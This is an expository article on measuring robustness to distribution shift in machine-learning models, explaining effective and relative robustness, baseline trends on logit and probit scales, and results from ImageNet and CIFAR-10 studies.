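# Controlling for in-distribution accuracy when comparing the robustness of model families

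## Why ordinary accuracy confounds comparisons of robustness

Robustness to distribution shift is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving right answers on data that differ from its training data. Models that score well on ordinary test data usually score well on shifted data too, so a high score on shifted data may reflect ordinary accuracy rather than robustness. Researchers control for ordinary accuracy by removing the part of a model's performance under shift that its ordinary accuracy accounts for, then comparing what remains. This control is needed most often for claims about model families, which are groups of models that share an architecture (the layout of the network) or a way of training.

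### Two test sets and two rankings

A distribution is the source that examples come from, such as photographs uploaded to one website in certain years and sorted by paid workers using a certain procedure. Developers train a model on one sample from the source and hold back another for testing. Accuracy on the held-back sample is in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Accuracy on a test set from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and the difference between the sources is the distribution shift.

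The shift can be large, as when a wildlife classifier has to work on pictures from cameras in new places. It can also be hard to see. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as possible. Models lost between 3 and 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test set and between 11 and 14 on the ImageNet one.

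*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two models facing the same shift. Model A scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B has the higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points under the shift and A loses only 5. Taori and colleagues would therefore call A the more robust model, and they describe ID accuracy as a confounder that hides this from anyone who looks at OOD accuracy alone.

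Both rankings are common. Taori and colleagues found that papers on robustness typically cited a higher score on the shifted test set as evidence of robustness. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the accuracy drop as a standard metric and treats a larger drop as a sign of lower robustness.

Ranking real systems by quality can give a very different order from ranking them by stability under shift. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict where a vehicle will go next. One was a deliberately naive model with no information about the road map or other road users. On held-out scenes chosen for their relevance to safety, its error in the final position grew by only 3%, from 10.96 to 11.29 metres. The error of Wayformer, a much stronger model, grew by 11%, from 2.11 to 2.36 metres. A weak predictor may degrade little,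 Navarro and colleagues write, "simply because it had little to lose". They therefore scored each model separately for quality and for stability under shift, and the two rankings were nearly inverse.

A milder case concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), models pre-trained on real data tended to perform better after the shift than the others, but their performance did not drop any less.

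### The baseline trend

Taori and colleagues get past the disagreement by asking what OOD accuracy an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would reach. They plot many ordinary models, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical one, and fit a curve through the points. This curve is the baseline trend. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

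logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w × logit(ID accuracy) + b

Here w and b are the slope and offset of the fit. The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 1.39, 90% into 2.20 and 99% into 4.60.

The rescaling is needed because accuracy must stay between 0 and 100%, while a straight line eventually leaves that range. Recht and colleagues first summarised their CIFAR-10 results with a line in plain percentages, which predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 43% on the original test set. The logit stretches the range over the whole number line. The probit, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, does nearly the same and turns 80% into 0.84 and 90% into 1.28. Recht and colleagues got better fits with the probit than with plain percentages. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in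 *Accuracy on the Line*, found that either rescaling made the linear fits much more precise.

R-squared is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 means every model falls exactly on the line. Miller and colleagues report 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, the new test set that Recht and colleagues had built, but 0.536 for wildlife classifiers trained from scratch. A model a few points above the line is rare enough among the ImageNet models to need an explanation, but among the wildlife classifiers it may be ordinary scatter.

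High values also occur outside image classification. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine language models the same questions under 24 configurations, with changes such as new wording or stray characters in the prompt. They counted a model as robust on a question if its answer never changed. Task performance explained 92.4% of the variance in this kind of robustness. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since a model that is nearly always right can rarely change its answer. But on the easiest dataset, the models reached 81% to 94% consistency, compared with the 33% to 54% expected from chance agreement.

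The choice of models for the fit also matters, because those models define zero effective robustness. Taori and colleagues used only standard models, trained on the usual ImageNet set alone and without any technique meant to improve robustness.

### Effective and relative robustness

Effective robustness is the vertical distance from the trend:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − predicted OOD accuracy

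If the trend had the invented values w = 1 and b = −0.5, we could calculate the effective robustness of A and B as follows. Model A's in-distribution accuracy of 80% has a logit of 1.39. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.89, which converts back to 70.8%, the accuracy expected of an ordinary model under the shift. Model A scored 75%, so its effective robustness is +4.2 points. Model B's in-distribution accuracy of 90% has a logit of 2.20, and subtracting 0.5 gives 1.70, which converts back to 84.5%. Model B scored 76%, so its effective robustness is −8.5 points.

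Taori and colleagues pair this with a second quantity, relative robustness, for cases where someone takes an existing model and applies a technique to it:

relative robustness = OOD accuracy with the technique − OOD accuracy without it

A technique can improve effective robustness and still have negative relative robustness. Suppose an ordinary model on the invented trend has 90% ID and 84.5% OOD accuracy, and a new way of training turns it into Model A, with 80% and 75%. Effective robustness rises from zero to +4.2 points, but the technique's relative robustness is −9.5 points, and the model is now worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues hold that a useful technique should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness, which few of the models in their study had.

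### Why the raw drop is not neutral

Ranking models by their drop from ID to OOD accuracy requires no fitted curve, but it assumes that OOD accuracy should rise one point for each point of ID accuracy. Model A is 10 points below Model B in ID accuracy and 1 point below it in OOD accuracy, so which model ranks as more robust depends on how much OOD accuracy should rise over those 10 points. Ranking by OOD accuracy assumes no rise, and B wins by 1 point. Ranking by the drop assumes a rise of exactly 10 points, and A wins by 9. The invented trend rises by 13.7 points between 80% and 90% ID accuracy, and A wins by 12.7 when measured against it.

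The drop therefore measures how far a model falls below the diagonal of the plot, the line on which OOD accuracy equals ID accuracy. This misleads when the real trend is not parallel to the diagonal, because ordinary models with different ID accuracies then lose different numbers of points. Recht and colleagues measured slopes of 1.11 for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10 in plain percentages. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one. The best CIFAR-10 model fell by 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method that does not use deep networks fell by 12.5, from 85.6% to 73.1%. Both are within 2 points of the fitted line, and nearly all of the difference between their drops is expected from their ID accuracies.

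A trend that is straight on the logit scale is curved in plain percentages, so comparing accuracy drops favors more accurate models in one part of the range and less accurate models in another. The table shows ordinary models along the invented trend, all with an effective robustness of zero.

| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Drop in points | Share of ID accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20.6% | 9.4 | 69% |
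| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 | 76% |
| 80% | 70.8% | 9.2 | 89% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 5.5 | 94% |

A model with 30% accuracy loses about as many percentage points as a model with 80% accuracy. In the ImageNet results of Recht and colleagues, a method from before the deep-learning era fell 11.0 points, from 35.1% to 24.1%, and ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network, fell 11.3 points, from 78.3% to 67.0%.

Dividing OOD accuracy by ID accuracy does not solve the problem, because the ratio rises with accuracy even for models with no special robustness, as the last column shows. The problem appears in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026), which trained small image classifiers to copy another model's attention maps (records of which parts of an image the network draws on). Across fifteen training runs, the ratio rose with training length (correlation 0.978), but robustness measured as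 distance from a fitted trend fell. Ponnock reports both results but calls the ratio "effective robustness", which can mislead anyone comparing numbers across papers.

Some comparisons need no correction for in-distribution accuracy. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, reports that the share of tasks completed fell from 97.8% to 70.1% for FastWAM and from 93.3% to 73.8% for π0.5. Because π0.5 was less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate after the shift, it is more robust by OOD accuracy, by the drop in accuracy, and by OOD accuracy relative to any trend that rises with in-distribution accuracy.

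### Three kinds of control

**Distance from a trend** controls for ID accuracy by calculation. The researcher compares each model's out-of-distribution accuracy with the value predicted from its ID accuracy, so the models can differ widely in ID accuracy. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) extends the method beyond images to systems that answer questions about a text, using the F1 score in place of accuracy. The method requires a good number of ordinary models, a trend that fits them closely, and an ID test set that matches the training data. The last requirement is difficult to meet when the models learned from different datasets, so Shi and colleagues use several ID test sets together.

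**Matching on accuracy or loss**, the error measure that training drives down, means comparing models with the same score. Researchers can choose finished models that match, or save copies during training and compare those at the same level. Ponnock saved copies every five epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. When in-distribution (ID) accuracy is equal, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, the drop, the ratio and the distance from a trend all rank the models in the same order. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give a near-match: two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored within a point of each other on a set of yes/no reading questions, but the larger gave consistent answers on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%. Matching is limited because two families may overlap in accuracy only over a narrow range, or not at all.

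Fixing the training recipe means training every model with the same data, image alterations, optimiser and number of epochs, while letting ID accuracy differ. Taori and colleagues did something close to this when they compared variants of one network, ResNet-50, so that every technique started from the same base model.

Models trained with the same recipe can still differ in how fully they are trained. Ponnock stopped every run when its ID accuracy stopped improving, but runs that differed only in random seed stopped as much as 145 epochs apart. Models trained to copy a teacher at first looked less robust than models that had started from the teacher's weights. When Ponnock let the copying runs finish, the gap shrank below a preset threshold in two of three seeds. Three seeds on a 100-class subset of ImageNet are limited evidence, but the result is a good reason to check that models match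 in accuracy as well as in recipe.

### Confounder or mediator

Taori and colleagues call ID accuracy a confounder. Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of the thing under study and the outcome. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, class it as a good control because adjusting for it removes a bias. A mediator lies on the path between cause and outcome, and they write that adjusting for one "will block the very effect we want to estimate".

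In a comparison of architectures, ID accuracy looks much like a mediator, because a better architecture raises ID accuracy, and higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy. Suppose a new design moves a model along the invented trend from 80% to 90% ID accuracy. Its OOD accuracy rises from 70.8% to 84.5%, which cuts the errors under shift almost in half. Its effective robustness stays at zero, so controlling for ID accuracy removes all of a real benefit from the comparison.

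This problem is well known in epidemiology. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) points out that adjusting for a mediator brings the estimate to exactly zero when the effect runs entirely through that mediator. When the mediated path and the remaining paths work in opposite directions, adjustment can exaggerate the effect or reverse its sign. In the paper's simulated data, women with more education had a breast cancer risk 2 percentage points higher, and adjusting for smoking, which education reduces, increased the difference to 13 points. Adjustment reverses the sign for the technique that turned a 90% model into Model A. The technique lowers OOD accuracy by 9.5 points in total but shows a gain of 4.2 points when ID accuracy is held equal.

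Strictly speaking, the confounder is usually the training recipe. Newer architectures tend to come with more data and longer training, which raise accuracy on both test sets whatever the architecture. Controlling for ID accuracy removes much of this advantage, but it also removes whatever the architecture itself contributed to ID accuracy. The scatter plot cannot separate the recipe's effect from the architecture's because, as *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* notes, confounders and mediators look the same in terms of statistical association. Separating them requires an experiment that keeps the recipe fixed and changes only the architecture.

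Matching models on accuracy without fixing the training recipe has a further weakness, which corresponds to another of the bad controls listed by Cinelli and colleagues. If a weaker architecture reaches the same ID accuracy as a stronger one, something else made up the difference, perhaps more varied training data. If that data also improves accuracy under shift beyond its effect on ID accuracy, the comparison wrongly attributes the extra improvement to the weaker architecture.

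The right comparison depends on the question. Someone choosing between Models A and B for a product, and expecting data like these two test sets, should choose B because it is more accurate on both. Model A is more interesting to a researcher who uses effective robustness to study whether a model family performs better under distribution shift than its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

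## Robustness methods tested on 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues made controlling for ID accuracy standard practice in image classification by applying it to most robustness methods available in 2020. They tested 204 existing ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and measured how far each model lay from the baseline trend. On natural images, most methods brought little or no effective robustness. Training on more data sometimes helped, but the gains were usually small.

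### Models and test sets

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and 50,000 more for testing. Taori and colleagues counted 78 standard models, 86 models with a robustness intervention and 30 models trained on much more data than ImageNet. The interventions included altering the training images, training against attacks and changing the architecture. These counts add up to 194, ten short of 204, because the paper's full list has 88 standard models instead of 78.

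The test conditions cover two types of shift. Natural shifts use unmodified images from a new source. Synthetic shifts alter existing images, for example by adding noise or blur. Four natural test sets matter most for comparisons of model families:

- ImageNet-V2, the set that Recht and colleagues built, has 10,000 new photographs.
- ObjectNet has photographs of objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
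- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, toys and embroidery.
- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes.

Researchers still use these sets. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) list ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch among their tests, and Ponnock used the same three.

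When a shifted test set covered only some ImageNet classes, Taori and colleagues computed in-distribution accuracy on those classes alone. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy caused by easier or harder classes would look like an effect of the shift.

### Architecture and training data

Among the standard models, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy with an R-squared of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet, so knowing a model's architecture would add little to the prediction. From 2012 to 2019, new architectures raised accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but the models stayed close to the same line relating the two. AlexNet, from 2012, has 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet and an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNet-V2. EfficientNet-B5, from 2019, has 83.1% and +0.2 points.

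Most robustness interventions also left models close to the line. Ordinary ResNet-50 networks from different sources ranged from −0.8 to +0.3 points relative to the line on ImageNet-V2, which gives a sense of the usual scatter. ResNet-50 networks trained with either mixup, which blends pairs of images, or AugMix, which combines simple image alterations, scored −0.5. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, scored −1.1. DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a damaged image-processing network, scored +0.7.

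Extra training data produced the clearest gains, though not in every model:

| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet photographs in 11,000 classes | 76.2% | +2.1 points |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images from Google's JFT collection | 88.3% | +1.1 points |
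| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | 79.2% | −0.23 points |

With 10,000 test images, chance can move a single model's accuracy by nearly a point. However, all four ResNeXt-101 models trained on the Instagram images scored between +1.3 and +1.6, so their gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain is still small. Even EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the study, lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with the 8.6 the trend predicted.

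The ResNet-152 result is less useful than it looks because the version trained on 11,000 classes is only about as accurate on ImageNet-V2 as the standard version, which was trained on ImageNet alone. Its extra effective robustness roughly makes up for its lower accuracy on ImageNet, which is about 2 points below the standard version's 78.3%.

The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet-101 and EfficientNet-L2 used the same 300 million images with different results. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may matter. They trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second, and on subsets of 500, 250 and 125 classes. This changed the networks' accuracy but not their effective robustness. These experiments only made ImageNet smaller, so they cannot rule out a benefit from adding data beyond it.

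Djolonga, Yung and colleagues studied 39 models at about the same time in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Most of the robustness measures they tested were little better than ImageNet accuracy at distinguishing types of model. They also increased pre-training from 1 million to 13 million images, with ten times as many training steps, and reported that errors under shift typically fell by 20% to 30%. These reductions are not adjusted for better ID accuracy, so they do not contradict the small effective robustness that Taori and colleagues found.

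### Adversarial training on video frames

An adversarial attack slightly changes the pixels of an image to make a model fail. Adversarial training uses the altered images as training data. It was the study's clearest example of a method that raises effective robustness but lowers relative robustness.

Taori and colleagues tested models on two sets of video clips, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, in which neighboring frames look nearly the same to a person. They first measured accuracy on one central frame from each clip and used it in place of in-distribution accuracy. They then looked at up to 20 similar frames around the central one and counted a clip as correct only if the model classified every frame correctly.

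On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. Their answers were much more stable across frames than those of ordinary models with the same accuracy on the central frame. But those built on ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so they got fewer clips right than an ordinary ResNet-50.

These two averages cover different groups of models. For the ResNet-50 versions alone, average effective robustness was +4.3 points. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the trend, the adversarially trained versions' lower accuracy on central frames should have reduced their accuracy under the shift by 12.8 points, but adversarial training offset 4.3 points of that drop, leaving a loss of 8.5.

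Adversarial training greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary images. ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on ImageNet with ordinary training, 62.4% after adversarial training against pixel changes of up to 4 steps on the usual 255-step scale, and 47.9% with changes of up to 8 steps. The ordinary network is therefore the better choice for labeling video frames correctly.

The result was closer on YTBB-Robust, where adversarially trained models averaged +4.9 points of effective robustness and the ResNet-50 versions averaged −0.7 points of relative robustness. Among the models trained on more data, only EfficientNet-L2 combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on both video sets (+2.4 and +7.4 points).

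### Synthetic and natural shifts

Researchers often test robustness on synthetic shifts because they can apply such shifts to any image. Taori and colleagues checked whether models that are robust to synthetic shifts are also robust to natural ones. They correlated models' effective robustness on the two kinds of shift, leaving out the standard models. The correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, a natural shift, was 0.24 for image corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Effective robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

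Robustness on some pairs of tests was correlated. The correlation was 0.61 between robustness to corruptions and robustness on the central frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.84 between robustness to attacks and stability across that dataset's neighboring frames. But training on a corruption did not reliably improve robustness on a test correlated with it. Robustness to changes in brightness had a correlation of up to 0.56 with robustness on ImageNet-V2, but a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNet-V2, well within the usual scatter.

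Earlier work by Gu and colleagues, which did not control for ID accuracy, reported correlations near 0.95 between stability on video and accuracy on images with altered brightness, hue or saturation. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. They attribute the difference partly to more careful cleaning of the video data and partly to ID accuracy, which raises scores on both tests. One of their models, trained on images with altered saturation, lost 1% of its accuracy on such images, compared with 12% for an ordinary model. On video, it lost 18% and the ordinary model lost 19%.

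### Where augmentation does work

ImageNet-R is the main exception. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R and DeepAugment and disputed the claim that robustness methods fail on natural shifts. The table gives their ResNet-50 results, converted from error rates to accuracy. ImageNet accuracy is measured only on the 200 classes in ImageNet-R.

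| Training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | Drop in points | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 | 39% |
| Pre-training on about 10 times more labeled data | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 | 40% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 | 51% |
| Adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 | 42% |

The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the standard one, so its 10.7-point advantage on ImageNet-R is clearly real even without comparing it to a trend. The adversarially trained network has the smallest drop but the lowest accuracy on both test sets.

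Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their own study and confirmed the exception. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix gave +10.2 points of effective robustness on ResNet-50 and +11.2 on ResNeXt-101. Some adversarially trained models also did well. One that included layers for removing noise from its internal features passed both tests, with +22.7 points of effective robustness and +5.7 of relative robustness.

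Models trained on more data reached up to +29.1 points on ImageNet-R, but this may not measure robustness to a new kind of image. ImageNet's collectors tried to exclude paintings and drawings, while Instagram contains many of them. Neither team knew how many were in the Instagram training data.

The gains from augmentation also depended on the shift. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to classify shopfronts in North America and tested them on shopfronts in France. The standard network's error rate rose from 27.2% in North America to 56.7% in France, and the best augmentation method reduced the error rate in France only to 55.4%. On photographs of clothing with changes in size, viewpoint or visibility, no method improved OOD performance much beyond what ID performance explained.

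Augmentation that distorts texture therefore seems to help when the natural shift also changes texture, which partly settles the dispute about synthetic tests. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the methods that helped with synthetic corruptions also helped on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Among interventions other than adversarial training, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R. Synthetic tests can predict robustness to a natural shift that resembles them, but are poor evidence of robustness in general.

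### Objections from the peer reviewers

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the study by Taori and colleagues, published the reviews. The meta-reviewer predicted that the study would become a starting point and benchmark for the field, but individual reviewers had several objections.

One reviewer thought that ImageNet was too narrow and too carefully curated to support general claims about natural variation. Taori and colleagues say they chose it because it had the most pre-trained models and robustness methods to compare. That justifies using ImageNet to survey existing methods, but it does not show that the findings apply to medical scans or text.

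Another reviewer doubted that a straight line on the logit scale was the best baseline. A single line had already failed to fit ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so the authors used two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. They acknowledge in the published paper that other shifts may follow other trends. A third reviewer accepted the concern but thought such failures could be useful, since a bad fit can reveal that a test set is unusual.

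The choice of ImageNet-V2 as the main example also drew criticism, because later work had traced much of its accuracy drop to statistical bias in how Recht and colleagues selected the images. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting for this bias shrinks the drop to 3.6%. Taori and colleagues answer that people classify the old and new images about equally well, so a robust model should too. The reviewer found this partly convincing but still preferred ObjectNet. The bias would affect the size of the drop more than effective robustness, because a bias that lowers every model's score also lowers the baseline trend.

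Relative robustness needs a starting model for comparison. A reviewer asked what that model should be when the intervention is a new architecture, and the published definition still doesn't specify one for two unrelated designs.

### Searching for models off the trend

In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) looked for more effectively robust models, which were rare, and tried to explain what they had in common. For CIFAR-10, they took three architectures and combined different kinds of data augmentation with various methods of pruning, which removed between 50% and 95% of the weights. For ImageNet, they studied 33 blends of CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, before and after further training on ImageNet.

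On CIFAR-10, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy well for shifts such as changes in brightness, but poorly for shifts that alter fine detail, such as added noise. Among networks produced by pruning methods that pick out a useful part of an untrained network, higher ID accuracy sometimes went with lower accuracy on noisy images. In those cases, ID accuracy is a poor control for comparing the pruned networks with one another.

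Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also tested several possible explanations for robustness. One of their measures uses the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. Changing the strength of these waves alters the image's overall look but mostly preserves recognisable shapes. CLIP models whose predictions changed less when the waves were altered had higher OOD accuracy, and the R-squared of this relationship was often 0.9 or more. But no measure explained robustness consistently across models and shifts. The team announced RobustNets, a collection of their CIFAR-10 models with varying levels of effective robustness, to help others continue the search.

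### Evaluations since 2020

Later studies have often kept the same test sets but changed how they control for in-distribution accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) largely follows the method of Taori and colleagues and reuses their software, but it measures robustness as the ratio of out-of-distribution to in-distribution accuracy.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also used a ratio when they compared 326 ImageNet models. They found that adversarial training raised OOD robustness but lowered ordinary accuracy, and that larger training sets improved most of the qualities they measured. Their OOD score combines ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three sets of images with altered or missing texture, so the adversarial training result fits the exception that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet-R. It does not show that adversarial training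 helps on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet.

A model with a better ratio can also be less accurate. On ImageNet-R, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept a larger share of its accuracy than the standard ResNet-50 but classified fewer images correctly.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on shifts of gradually increasing strength and finds that larger models' apparent robustness is partly due to their ID accuracy. For some shifts, the ranking of models changed as the shift grew stronger. A single test set covers only one strength, so a model's place above or below the trend may not hold for a milder or stronger version of the same shift.

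The value of augmentation may depend on whether training starts from pretrained weights. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared augmentation methods with large models on data without spurious features (features that predict the label in training but not after the shift). Some augmentation methods beat the large models when training started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, but not when it started from scratch.

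## Why very different models fall on one line

The baseline trend works as a control because models built in very different ways fall close to it. To test how far this regularity extends, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, counting copies saved during training. On many shifts, ID and OOD accuracy lie close to one straight line after probit scaling, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. One explanation concerns how the data change, and another concerns the tendency of models to fail on the same images.

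### How widely the line holds

The collection includes old methods such as nearest neighbors, which copies the label of the most similar training images, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. It also includes convolutional networks, as well as vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. The table shows how closely the models followed a line on several shifts.

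| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
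| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects on new background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photos, after earlier training on ImageNet | Photos from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos only | Photos from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

For the satellite images, the OOD score is accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world, usually Africa, so the shift covers both time and place. The rendered-object task is to estimate an object's position and orientation, which shows that the line also holds outside image classification.

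Miller and colleagues also varied individual model types on CIFAR-10. They changed the depth of a ResNet from 18 to 101 layers, tested it after each of 350 epochs, and trained it on between 1,000 and 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. They varied the settings and training data of two simpler methods as well. All these changes moved models along the same line, with an R-squared of 0.99. Results on the satellite images were similar. On shifts like these, measuring distance from the line therefore removes most differences that come from model size, training time or the amount of ID data.

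### What older theory could and could not explain

Earlier theory on distribution shift gives bounds of this form:

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ distance between the two distributions

Such a bound limits the gap between the two accuracies but allows any pattern within that limit. Some models lost 15 points on the first new CIFAR-10 test set, so the distance for that shift must be at least 15 points. The bound then allows a model with 85% ID accuracy to score anywhere from 70% to 100% under the shift. It is precise only when the distance is close to zero, and it then predicts that the two accuracies are equal. The measured OOD accuracies are clearly lower than the ID accuracies, yet easy to predict from them.

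In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht and colleagues offered a first explanation, which treats each test set as a mixture of easy and hard images, with more hard ones in the new set. Suppose 20% of the old images and 40% of the new ones are hard, and every model errs three times as often on hard images as on easy ones. A model with a 5% error rate on easy images then has an error rate of 7% on the old set and 9% on the new one. For a model with a 10% error rate on easy images, the rates are 14% and 18%. The new error rate is always 9/7 of the old one, so the models fall on a straight line.

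This line is straight in plain percentages, but the measured trends are straighter after probit scaling. Recht and colleagues later replaced the two groups with a continuous scale of hardness, normally distributed across images, and gave each model a single level of skill. This version produces a straight line after probit scaling. Miller and colleagues object that nobody knows what hardness or skill corresponds to in real images, and that neither version predicts which shifts will not produce a line.

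### The Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues instead described the data themselves, in a setting simple enough for a proof:

1. Each example is a list of d numbers with a label of +1 or −1, both equally likely. Examples of the first class scatter around a mean μ and examples of the second around −μ. The scatter is normal, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction.
2. The shift multiplies the class mean by α and the noise by γ. It also moves the mean by a distance β in a random direction Δ. The new mean is αμ + βΔ and the new standard deviation is γσ.
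3. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the d numbers, with weights θ, and answers with the sign of the sum. The choice of weights must not depend on Δ. Any classifier trained only on the original data meets this condition.

The probit of such a classifier's ID accuracy is the distance from the class mean to the classifier's decision boundary, in units of σ. Replacing the old mean and noise with the new ones gives:

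probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The last factor measures how far the random direction Δ lines up with the classifier's own weights. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this factor is close to zero. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line on the probit scale is no more than:

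(β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The limit shrinks as one over the square root of d, so a hundred times as many dimensions make it ten times smaller.

The simulation used α = 0.7 and γ = 1, which gives a slope of 0.7. An ID accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying that by 0.7 gives 0.90, which converts back to an OOD accuracy of 81.5%. An ID accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.64, which becomes 1.15 and converts to an OOD accuracy of 87.5%.

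The simulation had 100,000 dimensions, with β = 0.5 and σ of about 0.03. The theorem then guarantees, with 95% probability, that a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has between 77.7% and 84.9% accuracy under the shift. With 1,000 dimensions and everything else unchanged, the range would be 32% to 99%, too wide for ID accuracy to guarantee much. The number of classifiers matters much less, since a range that holds for 3,000 of them at once is only about 1.8 times as wide as the range for one.

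Nearest neighbors and random forests followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof does not cover them. The two-class model does not reproduce every feature of the measured lines. Its line always passes through 50% accuracy on both axes, which is chance level for two classes. But the ImageNet fit in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives 38% accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for a classifier with 50% on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, 50% is far above chance, so a two-class model is a poor guide to the position of the measured line.

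### When the line should break

The Gaussian model is most useful for working out when a line should fail. The proof assumes that the shift direction is unrelated to the classifier, but an attacker who knows the weights can point the shift against them. Miller and colleagues simulated this with a displacement only 3% as long as the random one. By the formula above, a targeted classifier with 90% ID accuracy would drop to about 66% instead of 81.5%.

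Adversarial attacks on real networks have a similar effect. CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training classify 0% to 10% of images correctly under a standard attack. An adversarially trained network can reach about 65% under attack and 91% on unaltered images. Ordinary accuracy therefore does not predict accuracy under attack.

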